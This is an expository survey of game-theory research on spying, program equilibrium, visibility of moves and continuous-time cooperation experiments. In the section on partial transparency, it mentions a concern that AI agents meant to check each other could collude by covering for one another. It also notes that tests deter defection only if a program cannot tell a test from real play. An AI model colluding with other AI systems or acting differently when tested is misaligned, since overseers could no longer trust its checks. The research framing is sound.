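Sometimes a player has to pay to discover another's intentions. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), both players choose their strategies before play begins, and one can buy noisy information about how the other plans to respond. Spying on a plan for responding can be worthwhile, but spying on a single planned move would be pointless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the spy should defect in any case.

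Suppose Ann will move first in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ben has already committed either to copy her move or to defect whatever she does. Ann should cooperate only if he will copy her, so she would like to know his plan. She will pay for a report on it only if she is uncertain, and Ben will keep her uncertain only if both plans earn him the same on average. If Ann always buys a report and acts on it, the two plans earn the same only when reports are right 60% of the time, and each then earns Ben 2.2 on average. If reports were more accurate, he would always plan to copy her, and she would have no reason to buy one.

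Solan and Yariv's general results for games with two options per player fit this example. The price of information affects whether the spy buys it but not which information the spy buys, and the spy treats a noisy report as if it were certain. They also study a market in which a newcomer can spy on an established firm before deciding whether to enter. Newcomers spy only when the established firm would gain from visibly committing to a plan. In an earlier version, *Games with Espionage* (1998), they find that when spying is cheap enough, some established firms plan to fight newcomers and others plan to give way.

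Spying may benefit its target more than the spy. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) studies a newcomer that spies on an established firm's actions, while the firm can try to distort what the newcomer learns. If both know how accurate the spying is, the established firm gains from it, and gains more as accuracy increases, while a newcomer with a fairly accurate source does worse. If only the newcomer knows how accurate its source is, it benefits from having an accurate one.

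### Reading the other player's program

Instead of choosing a move, each player could submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit a 1988 paper by Howard with the idea and Tennenholtz (2004) with developing it further formally.

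The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets R. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most P. These programs provide what translucency had to assume: they cooperate by default, they punish any departure, and neither player can switch after the other's program has read theirs. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives price-matching promises and legal contracts as everyday examples of similar commitments. Cooperation between players can also harm outsiders, since price matching can keep prices at the level a monopolist would charge.

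According to Halpern and Pass, program equilibrium permits more outcomes than translucency does if translucent players also expect each other to remain rational after a switch. A program can carry out a punishment that no rational player would choose. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punishment is to defect.

Requiring an exact copy is impractical, because two programs that behave identically would defect against each other if one contained an extra comment. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that avoid this problem by running the other player's program to see what it does. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability without running the other program, and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. When two copies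 meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates without running another and the rest copy it. Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

Another approach uses proofs, as in DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, because Löb's theorem in logic implies that the proof exists even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. No program can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without proof.

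### When programs see only part of each other

Real players seldom see each other's complete decision rules. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study what happens when programs get only partial information. They worry that AI agents meant to check one another's work could cooperate by covering for each other.

The players choose from eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, DupocBot, and TitForTatBot, which does whatever the other program would do against an unconditional cooperator. The payoffs are the standard ones minus 1, so mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 0. The researchers used computer-checked proofs to establish what each program does against every other, except in two pairings that depend on an unsolved problem in logic.

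The researchers first let the programs read each other completely. Some equilibria had full cooperation, one had mutual cooperation 11/18 of the time, and others had only defection. To see which would emerge, they simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator all survived.

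DupocBot's payoffs help explain why defection loses out. It earns 2 against a copy of itself and 0 against a constant defector, while a constant defector earns 0 against either. A few DupocBots among constant defectors therefore lose nothing when they meet a defector and gain when they meet each other. In the two-step game, cooperators still had some reason for fear because they had to give up some payoff to change nets and retaliate, whereas DupocBot can retaliate without giving up any.

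To model partial transparency, the researchers gave each program a list of probabilities for which of the eight programs was its opponent. Programs similar to the actual opponent, in behaviour or in code, were given higher probabilities. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Each program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least a set level, called its caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

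| Caution | Similarity in behaviour | Similarity in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%.

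The sharp thresholds depend partly on how the researchers resolved the two uncertain pairings. Under the alternative assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their information. A program always receives the same list for a given opponent, and the actual opponent has the highest probability on it. A program that picked the most likely opponent would therefore be right even at very low transparency.

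More information does not help if it reveals nothing about what a player will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts as they please, every equilibrium without randomising has the same outcome as one in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. They give the example of testing a program on sample inputs, which deters defection only if the program can't tell a test from the real interaction. Similarly, Ben could inspect Ann's boat every morning and learn nothing useful if she can pick up extra nets at sea.

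## Does seeing the partner's current move help cooperation in repeated play?

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who sees its partner cooperate can safely defect, because the partner's choice is final. In repeated play the partner can retaliate in the next round, so seeing its move early might harm cooperation less. Unakafov and colleagues tested this by simulating the evolution of strategies in repeated transparent games, where p_see is each player's chance of seeing the other's current choice before making its own. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed when p_see was high. But *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Ghidoni and Suetens, 2022) found that people can cooperate far more when one player sees the other's move before choosing.

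### Twelve probabilities, a billion generations

In the simulations, a player's probability of cooperating depends only on the previous round and what the player has seen of the partner's current move. The previous round has four possible outcomes, since each of the two players either cooperated or defected. In the current round, the player has seen the partner cooperate, seen it defect or seen nothing. A strategy therefore consists of 12 probabilities, one for each combination. Each must be between 0.001 and 0.999, so every player occasionally makes mistakes.

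Each run began with five random strategies in an infinitely large population. Strategies that earned more than average in infinitely repeated games became more common, and those that fell below 0.1% of the population died out. About every 100 generations, a new random strategy entered in small numbers. The researchers ran 80 simulations of a billion generations for each of six values of p_see, up to 0.5, the maximum for equally fast players. The payoffs were standard for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1), so the temptation to defect was larger than in the earlier examples, where T = 4.

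The table gives each strategy's average share of the population, in per cent. It omits two minor strategies.

| Strategy | p_see = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 62.9 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| A more forgiving version of it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 6.0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 36.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Leader-Follower | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 17.8 |
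| Constant defection | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Rare, short-lived strategies | 0.5 | 18.9 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 59.8 | 66.7 |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action if the partner cooperated (a payoff of R or T), and usually switches if the partner defected (S or P). Two such players keep cooperating until one defects by mistake. Both then defect for a round, after which they usually return to cooperation. Generous tit for tat cooperates if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and sometimes even if the partner defected.

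Generous tit for tat almost vanishes once players have a 10% chance of seeing each other's choices. At that level, a strategy that cooperates unless it sees the partner defecting does better, because it forgives past defections but avoids some new ones.

Some visibility also protects win-stay lose-shift against constant defectors. In the simultaneous game, a player who follows the rule strictly cooperates in every other round against a constant defector, so its payoff alternates between 0 and 1. The defector averages 3, as much as two cooperators earn from each other. If p_see is 0.4, the player sees the defection in 40% of the rounds in which it was about to cooperate, and defects instead. The defector then exploits it in 37.5% of rounds and averages 2.5.

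Cooperation breaks down, though, at higher levels of visibility. Unakafov and colleagues counted a run as cooperative if the population's average payoff was above 2.7. Most runs were cooperative at low p_see, but far fewer were at 0.4 and 0.5, where the average payoff was around 2.

### Why a clear view undermines cooperation

Seeing the partner's choice protects a player from defectors, but it also lets the player exploit cooperators. One variant of win-stay lose-shift follows the usual rule when it can't see the partner's choice and defects whenever it can. According to Unakafov and colleagues, this variant can displace ordinary win-stay lose-shift at any p_see above 0, but it does badly against other strategies and Leader-Follower soon replaces it. High visibility also makes every strategy more predictable, so new strategies that can exploit the current one keep appearing. This is why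 short-lived strategies make up two thirds of the population when p_see is 0.5.

When two Leader-Follower players meet at that level, whichever chooses first defects, and the other sees this and cooperates. The follower gets 0, although it could have got 1 by defecting. Since each player is equally likely to go first, both average (T + S)/2 = 2.5 in the long run. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation but much more than the 1 from mutual defection.

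In successful Leader-Follower strategies, followers limit exploitation by constant defectors by cooperating less often after a round of mutual defection. In one version that Unakafov and colleagues analyse, the follower then cooperates only a third of the time. At a p_see of 0.5, a constant defector can exploit this version in only a quarter of rounds and earns an average payoff of 2, less than the 2.5 that Leader-Follower players earn with each other.

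The outcome depends on R, the reward for mutual cooperation. When the researchers varied R and kept the other payoffs fixed, cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility once R reached about 3.2. At lower values, taking turns to exploit each other earns almost as much as mutual cooperation and is less vulnerable to defectors. Greater visibility still reduced cooperation at every value of R. When R was 3.6 or more, uncooperative strategies made up a negligible share of the population at a p_see of 0, less than 5% at 0.3 and more than 5% at 0.5.

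Unakafov and colleagues suggest that the cause may be unequal information rather than the amount of information. When p_see is 0.5, in every round one player sees the other's choice and the other sees nothing. The simulations can't separate the two explanations because choices are final, so the players can never both see each other's choice before making their own. In the two-step game of boats and nets, both players saw each other's preparations and could still respond, and visibility made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. That fits the suggestion, but the two-step game also penalized switching, which discouraged late defection.

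### People who move in turn

Ghidoni and Suetens recruited 540 people in Valencia to play 50 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas each, changing partners between games. Some pairs chose simultaneously in every round. In the other pairs, one player chose first and the second saw that choice before responding. A random draw set the order of moves for the whole game. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ of 0.5 or 0.75. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set at 32, 40 or 48.

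Standard theory predicts no difference between simultaneous and sequential play. In both, cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is true of every combination of R and δ except R = 32 with δ = 0.5. But this calculation assumes that players know each other's strategies. If they don't, the player who moves second has an advantage, because seeing the partner's move removes the risk of cooperating while the partner defects in that round.

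Suppose that R is 40 and δ is 0.5, so that a game lasts two rounds on average. Each player chooses at the start between always defecting and GRIM, which cooperates until the partner defects. In the simultaneous game, the expected totals are:

- 80 each if both play GRIM;
- 50 each if both always defect;
- 37 for GRIM and 75 for constant defection if they meet.

These totals form a Stag Hunt. Playing GRIM is worthwhile only if a player thinks the partner is more than 72% likely to play it too. A second mover can play GRIM whatever she expects of her partner, because she sees a first-round defection in time to defect as well, and so gets 50 instead of 37. A first mover who understands this can expect her to reciprocate, so he has good reason to cooperate.

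The next table compares the confidence players need in the simultaneous game with how often participants cooperated. The cooperation rates are for the first rounds of the last 20 games, after participants had time to learn.

| R | δ | Confidence needed in simultaneous play | Cooperation, simultaneous | Cooperation, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Never enough | 3% | 7% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 81% | 25% | 65% |
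| 40 | 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 54% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 92% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 27% | 79% | 84% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 16% | 96% | 93% |

Sequential play raised cooperation by 38 to 41 percentage points in the three cases where cooperation could be an equilibrium but required the most confidence in the partner. The differences in the other three cases were not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, *Empirical evidence on repeated sequential games* (2019), Ghidoni and Suetens reported that mutual cooperation in the three cases with large increases rose from 8% to 58% of pairs, from 2% to 45% and from 28% to 89%.

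Some participants did not simply maximise their own payoffs. When R was 32 and δ was 0.5, a selfish second mover would always have defected, yet second movers cooperated 44% of the time after the first mover cooperated. A few people made most of these choices. A few other second movers kept defecting on cooperators even when cooperation paid very well. In the earlier version of the paper, participants who had preferred to split money equally in a separate task were about 8 percentage points more likely to reciprocate.

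Other experiments suggest that moving in turn does not always help cooperation. According to Ghidoni and Suetens, Kartal and Müller found a gain of about 20 points in a repeated game where selfish players could not sustain cooperation. In one-off games, the effect varies with the payoffs and the participants.

### Can both findings be right?

The payoffs explain only part of the difference between the simulations and the experiment. If the experimental payoffs are rescaled so that T is 5 and P is 1, as in the simulations, the three values of R become about 2.1, 3.4 and 4.7. The two higher values lie in the range where cooperation prevailed in the simulations even at high visibility. But at the lowest value, 32 points before rescaling, mutual cooperation earned barely more than the average of 31 that players would get by taking turns to exploit each other. This should favour Leader-Follower,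 yet with δ = 0.75 sequential play still raised cooperation by 40 percentage points.

The order of play is a more promising explanation. In the simulations with a p_see of 0.5, either player could go first in any round, so the players swapped roles often enough to earn the same in the long run. In the experiment, the order stayed fixed throughout each game. A leader who always defected would have earned 50 per round, while a follower who cooperated would have earned only 12, less than the 25 she could get by defecting. Leader-Follower was therefore unlikely to become established.

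The simulations also leave out the losses from being exploited, a risk that sequential play reduced for people. The simulated games never end, so being exploited once doesn't lower a player's average payoff if the player then stops cooperating. In the experiment, games lasted two or four rounds on average, so being exploited even once lowered a player's payoff substantially. Cooperation was also almost universal in the simulated simultaneous game, so seeing the partner's move could increase it only slightly. In the three experimental cases where sequential play helped, between 16% and 51% of simultaneous choices were cooperative.

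Finally, strategies that exploit a visible cooperator had a billion generations to evolve in the simulations. People played only 50 games, and many may not have wanted to exploit a cooperator anyway. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, second movers reciprocated it more than 70% of the time.

These explanations are compatible, but neither study tests them against each other. An experiment could do so by randomizing the order of moves in every round and varying the expected length of the game. If the changing order is responsible, cooperation should fall even in short games. If the simulations differ mainly because their games never end, the benefit of sequential play should shrink as games get longer.

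### When following pays

Unakafov and colleagues also simulated repeated play of Bach-or-Stravinsky, a game in which two concert-goers prefer different concerts. A pair can average at most a payoff of 3.5 each, which requires that in every round one player insists on their preferred concert and the other accommodates.

When players can't see their partner's current move, the population is 37.5% turn-takers, who alternate between the two concerts, and 62.5% challengers. When two challengers play each other, both insist until one accommodates by mistake. The loser then keeps accommodating and the winner keeps insisting until another mistake starts a new contest.

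Leader-Follower takes over as visibility increases, making up 74.6% of the population at a p_see of 0.4 and 100% at 0.5. In this game, a Leader-Follower player insists unless it sees its partner insist. At a p_see of 0.5, two such players always coordinate, and each averages the full 3.5. At 0.4, neither player sees the other's choice in a fifth of rounds. If both insist in all of those rounds, they average only 3.2.

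The strategy is much more successful here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because following is in the follower's interest. A player who sees the other insist gets 3 by accommodating and 2 by insisting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower gives up 1 to let the leader have 5 and must rely on leading in later rounds to make up for it.

### Humans and macaques at a transparent screen

Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision game*, tested this game with 19 pairs of people and nine pairs of rhesus macaques. The players sat face to face across a transparent touchscreen and could see each other reach for a red or a blue target. Each had first learned alone that one colour gave a larger reward, and partners had learned to prefer different colours. Choosing the same target earned both players a bonus, but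 the player who preferred that colour got 4 units and the other got 3. The rewards were money for people and liquid for monkeys. The researchers did not explain the payoffs to the human players but did prompt them to pay attention to their partners' choices.

Ten of the 19 human pairs took turns, either from one trial to the next or in longer blocks. Five settled on one player's colour, and four did not coordinate successfully. None of the macaque pairs took turns, but all learned to coordinate over several sessions. Five pairs settled on one colour and four on one side of the screen. The colours swapped sides at random, so monkeys that always chose the same side got roughly equal rewards without having to watch each other.

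All five macaque pairs that settled on a colour chose the one the faster monkey preferred. This resembles Leader-Follower, but the slower monkey may simply have learned from its rewards that its partner rarely changed colour. To test whether monkeys could respond to a partner's current move, the researchers trained two of them with a human who switched colours about every 20 trials, and both learned to follow. In one late session, a monkey touched its preferred colour at almost the same moment as the human did, but waited about a quarter of a second longer when the human was choosing the other colour.

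The researchers then covered part of the screen so that the monkeys could see the human's face but not the reaching hand. Both monkeys went back to choosing mostly their own colours, even though the human kept switching as before. This is strong evidence that they had been following the visible movement rather than remembering the pattern of rewards.

When the two trained monkeys played each other, they began to alternate between colours in long blocks, with the faster monkey usually getting its preferred colour. In the session with the clearest alternation, the estimated chance that a monkey could see its partner's move correlated with how often it followed, at about 0.65 from trial to trial and above 0.9 when averaged over eight trials. This is close to what the simulations predict for high visibility, but it comes from a single pair after special training. With untrained partners, the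 trained monkeys did not alternate, and in all three pairs that settled on a colour, the trained monkey gave way.

Human turn-taking was less competitive. The faster player often moved first to the partner's colour, giving up the larger reward, and each player was faster when choosing their own colour in only one of the ten turn-taking pairs. People may still have used what they saw. The average gap between partners' actions was 103 milliseconds in turn-taking pairs and 61 milliseconds in the others, which suggests that turn-takers waited for each other more.

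It is less certain that visibility made people take turns. Moeller and colleagues did not test human pairs with an opaque screen, and they note that 50–60% of people took turns in other versions of the game where participants knew the payoffs. Understanding the game may have mattered more. After the session, 14 of the 20 turn-takers could explain the payoffs, compared with one of the other 18 participants.

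## What happens as players react faster?

In a game played in rounds, a player who defects on a cooperator keeps the advantage until the round ends. Shorter rounds make that advantage worth less. If players can change their actions at any moment, the advantage lasts only until the other player notices and responds.

Suppose Ann and Ben fish for exactly one hour, and what each earns at any moment depends on how many nets both have out. If Ann puts out an extra net, Ben needs a minute to notice and do the same. The reaction lag τ is the time before one player can respond to the other's change of action, as a fraction of the whole interaction, so here τ is 1/60. If Ann adds a net early in the hour, she exploits Ben for one minute but loses the benefits of restraint for the rest of the hour. In the last minute she has nothing to lose, because Ben can no longer respond in time. Theorists disagree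 about whether this temptation at the end also destroys cooperation earlier on.

### Rival predictions

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) describes three competing predictions for a Prisoner's Dilemma played continuously for a fixed time. The simplest treats the reaction lag as the length of a round, so Ann and Ben's hour becomes a game of 60 rounds. Backward induction then predicts defection in every round, however short the lag, because a shorter lag only adds rounds.

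In *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, Simon and Stinchcombe (1989) instead treat continuous time as the limit of shorter and shorter rounds. Backward induction has to start from the last moment at which anyone can act, but continuous time has no such moment, because there is always a later one before the end. They limit how often players can switch, and repeatedly discard any strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is cooperation from start to finish.

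Roy Radner had reached a similar conclusion in 1986 for games played in rounds. He assumed that players accept any strategy that earns within some small amount ε of the best one. Pairs of such strategies are called ε-equilibria, and in a long enough game they include pairs in which both players cooperate until nearly the end.

The third prediction is that nearly any course of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection. James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod (1993) found this by assuming that a player who changes action cannot change back for a short time, and then letting that time shrink to zero.

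Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance (1993) studied spatial versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that cooperation disappeared when players moved at different times instead of all at once. They concluded that simultaneous moves can artificially increase cooperation. If that were true of people too, removing rounds should reduce cooperation.

### Sixty seconds of Prisoner's Dilemma

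Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Their interest came partly from a computer system that airlines began using in the early 1990s to adjust their fares quickly and monitor rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion.

In the experiment, students played in pairs for 60 seconds and then changed partners, for 32 periods. They could switch between cooperating and defecting as often as they liked, and the computer showed each switch to the partner within 50 milliseconds. Payoffs accumulated throughout each period. Friedman and Oprea set R at 10 and S at 0, and called the other two payoffs x (T) and y (P). A full period of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, worth 50 cents.

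Other groups played the same games with less opportunity to respond. In one version, the computer divided each 60-second period into eight subperiods, and players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each subperiod. In the one-shot version, they learned it only at the end of the whole period. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation in the last 20 periods, after they had gained some experience.

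| Temptation x | Punishment y | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs strongly affected cooperation with eight subperiods but had very little effect in continuous time. Even with a strong temptation to defect and little to gain from cooperation (x = 18, y = 8), the median pair in continuous time cooperated for 81% of the period.

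The computer chose each player's starting action at random, so only a quarter of pairs began in mutual cooperation. Of the rest, 95% eventually reached it, in a median time of 2.9 seconds. Typically one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later. The player who switched first risked little, because they could switch back almost at once if their partner did not follow.

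Cooperation then usually lasted until the final seconds. In 48% of cases, neither player ended it, and in another 30% someone did so only once, typically with less than three seconds left. The partner's median response time was 0.62 seconds, or about 1% of the period. Some players defected earlier, apparently to test whether their partner was paying attention. When this happened before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85% of the time. A few players tried to exploit the lag by defecting and switching back before their partner could respond, but one such "blitz" earned only a fraction of a penny.

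These results contradict the prediction of constant defection and come close to Simon and Stinchcombe's prediction of full cooperation. They are also compatible with Bergin and MacLeod's result, but almost any outcome would be. Huberman and Glance's warning did not apply to these pairs, who moved at different times and cooperated more than players who moved at the same time.

### Why a short lag protects cooperation

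Friedman and Oprea explain the results with a version of Radner's argument. The period runs from time 0 to time 1. A player with a "cutoff strategy" cooperates until a chosen time and then defects until the end. If the partner defects first, the player defects as soon as the lag allows.

Suppose Ben's cutoff is u. If Ann knew this, her best reply would be to defect at u − τ, so that his response would come just when he was going to defect anyway. She would earn

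10(u − τ) + xτ + y(1 − u).

If she plans to cooperate to the end instead, Ben exploits her for a time τ before she can respond, and she earns

10u + 0 × τ + y(1 − u − τ).

The second amount is smaller by (x + y − 10)τ. This difference does not depend on u, so it is the most Ann can lose by planning to cooperate to the end, whatever cutoff Ben has chosen. Greed (T − R) is x − 10 and fear (P − S) is y, so her maximum loss is the sum of greed and fear times the reaction lag.

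A player can lose much more by defecting too early than by planning to cooperate to the end. If Ann defects a time z before Ben would have, and z is longer than the lag τ, she earns (10 − y)(z − τ) less than with her best reply. With x = 18, y = 4 and a lag of 0.01, she loses at most 0.12 points by planning to cooperate to the end, but 2.94 by defecting half a period too early. With eight subperiods the lag is 0.125, and the corresponding losses are 1.5 and 2.25 points, so the case for waiting is much weaker.

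Backward induction still works in principle. Whatever Ben's cutoff is, Ann could gain by defecting slightly earlier, and he could then gain by defecting earlier still. But when the lag is short, each step gains very little, and a player who defects long before the partner's cutoff loses a lot. Cooperation can therefore survive if players ignore small gains.

In the two-step game of boats and nets, where switching carried a penalty, visibility reduced greed much more than fear. Here switching carries no penalty and payoffs accumulate over time, so a shorter lag reduces the gain from exploiting a partner and the loss from being exploited by the same proportion.

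### Predicting when cooperation ends

In practice Ann does not know Ben's cutoff, so Friedman and Oprea ask which cutoffs would earn her at least as much on average as planning to cooperate to the end. By defecting first, she gets x during the lag, when she would otherwise have got 0 while Ben exploited her. But she also gives up 10 − y for each unit of time that Ben would have kept cooperating. At the earliest worthwhile cutoff, the two effects balance:

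(10 − y) × (average time that Ben would have kept cooperating) = xτ.

Suppose that players' cutoffs are spread evenly between this time and the end of the period. The average time is then half of that interval, so the interval must have a length of 2xτ/(10 − y). Cooperation ends when the first of the two players defects. For there to be an even chance that both are still cooperating, each must be cooperating with a probability of 1/√2, or about 71%. This gives a predicted median cooperation rate of

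1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y).

With x = 18 and y = 4, the formula becomes 1 − 4.24τ. For continuous play, where τ is about 0.01, it predicts 96% cooperation, and the observed median was 89%. For eight subperiods it predicts 47%, and the observed median was 50%.

Because Friedman and Oprea developed the formula after seeing these results, they ran three new sessions to test it. These used the same payoffs but divided the period into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. The formula predicts no cooperation with two or four subperiods, and rates of 72%, 86% and 93% with 15, 30 and 60. Cooperation did not become established with two or four subperiods. It then rose almost linearly as the lag shortened, staying close to the predictions. With one-second subperiods, it nearly reached the level of continuous play.

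The formula was less accurate for the mildest dilemma. With x = 14, y = 4 and eight subperiods, it predicts 59%, but the median was 75%. Friedman and Oprea also acknowledge that they did not fully justify assuming that players use only cutoff strategies and spread their cutoffs evenly. Other ε-equilibria exist, and mutual defection from the start is still an exact equilibrium.

### Stopping the clock

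Human reaction times prevent a direct test of theories in which players respond instantly. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, avoid this problem by pausing the game clock, a method Calford (2016) describes in detail in a doctoral thesis. Two players each decide when to enter a market. Together they do best if both wait until 40% of the game has passed, but each would like to enter just before the other. When one player enters, the computer stops the clock for several seconds. If the other enters during the pause, both have entered at the same moment in game time.

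With the pause, almost everyone waited until about 40% of the game had passed. When the researchers divided the game into 16 steps instead, almost everyone entered at the first opportunity.

They then removed the pause and varied the speed of the game, which changed how much of the game passed while a player was reacting. Exact equilibrium theory predicts that any reaction lag should make players enter immediately. Players did so when the lag was long, but when it was short enough they waited almost as long as they had with the pause. As in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, behaviour changed gradually with the lag.

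Calford and Oprea argue that faster reactions change the risk from not knowing what the other player will do. They get accurate predictions from a rule called minimax regret. A player works out the most that each plan could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, then picks the plan with the smallest maximum shortfall. In Friedman and Oprea's game, the maximum shortfall from planning to cooperate to the end is (x + y − 10)τ. Calford's thesis reports that minimax regret also matches the cooperation rates in earlier continuous-time Prisoner's Dilemmas almost exactly.

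Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, in *Time Flies*, object that no real player can respond instantly, so there is always a time near the end when it is too late to punish a defector. They also point out that theories of instant response predict a sudden change in behaviour, whereas the experiments show a gradual one. These are good objections to Simon and Stinchcombe's theory as an account of the experiments, but they don't apply to Friedman and Oprea's formula, which includes a lag and predicts a gradual change.

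Their own explanation is that players lose track of exactly where they are in the game. Suppose that R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and that a player trying to defect in the last round is equally likely to act one round early, on time or too late. Over the last two rounds, acting early earns 5 and then 1, because the partner retaliates. Acting on time earns 4 and then 5, and acting too late earns 4 twice. The average total is about 7.7, less than the 8 from cooperating in both rounds. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in this model too. Cheikbossian and colleagues propose an experiment in which players don't know exactly which round they are in.

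### Fixed and random endings

If cooperation unravels because players know when the game will end, an unpredictable ending should help sustain it. Pedro Dal Bó (2005) found that people playing in rounds cooperated more when the game ended at random than when they knew its length. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested whether this was also true when players could respond quickly.

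Their participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, played 23 games each and never met the same partner twice. They could switch actions on a touch screen about six times a second. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point per second, and mutual defection earned them nothing. If one player defected while the other cooperated, the defector gained 2 points per second and the cooperator lost 2. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. Others could end at any moment, but lasted 20 or 60 seconds on average.

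| Length | Ending | Mean cooperation | Median cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fixed | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| 60 seconds | Random | 66.9% | 84.8% |
| 20 seconds | Fixed | 63.3% | 79.2% |
| 20 seconds | Random | 52.3% | 47.0% |

These figures cover all 23 games and count each player's own cooperation. From the 13th game on, median cooperation in the fixed 60-second games was 91%, close to Friedman and Oprea's results. In the longer games, the type of ending made no significant difference. In the shorter games, people cooperated more when they knew when the game would end, the opposite of what Dal Bó had found.

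Players also kept cooperating for longer as they gained experience, whereas in games with rounds people tend to learn to defect sooner. In the fixed 60-second games, cooperation broke down for good about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7 seconds before the end in the last five. In the 20-second games, this gap shrank from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds. Players also got faster at punishing defection, but this did not account for the change.

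None of the equilibrium theories predicts that a known ending should help. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people learn from their own results, and that random endings make the advantage of cooperating harder to see. A constant defector could exploit a conditional cooperator for about 1.5 seconds before the cooperator responded. This is a small gain in a game of 20 or 60 seconds, but some random games ended so soon that the defector came out ahead. A constant defector facing a conditional cooperator could expect 0.14 points per second in the fixed 20-second games and 0.48 in the random ones, while two conditional cooperators earned 1 point per second each in both.

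The researchers ran another set of games to test whether the problem was the varying length or the uncertainty. These games had the same lengths as the short random ones, but players knew each game's length in advance. After adjustment for differences between participants, cooperation was 7 percentage points higher than with random endings, and in the fixed 20-second games it was almost 12 points higher. Varying length and uncertainty therefore both seem to reduce cooperation.

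Bigoni and colleagues think that their findings may help explain why two ferry companies on the English Channel raised their prices substantially as competition from the Channel Tunnel approached. The usual theory suggests that the companies should instead have started to undercut each other once they knew that their profitable duopoly would soon end.

### More than two players

Fast responses increase cooperation much less in larger groups. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014) gave each member of a four-person group 25 tokens to keep or contribute. A contributed token paid 0.3 to every member, including the contributor, so contributing a token cost the giver 0.7 but raised the group's total by 0.2. In some groups, members could change their contributions at any time during ten minutes. In others, they chose once a minute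 without seeing each other's current choices.

Without communication, contributions were low and declined over time, whether players chose continuously or once a minute. The median contribution in continuous time was about 16% of the maximum, and the improvement over once-a-minute choices was small and statistically weak.

The researchers attribute this to coordination problems. In a pair, a player who briefly switches to cooperation is clearly inviting the partner to follow. In a group of four, the others may wait for someone else to respond, or be unsure how much to contribute. Even if three members contribute, each gets back only 0.9 for every token they put in.

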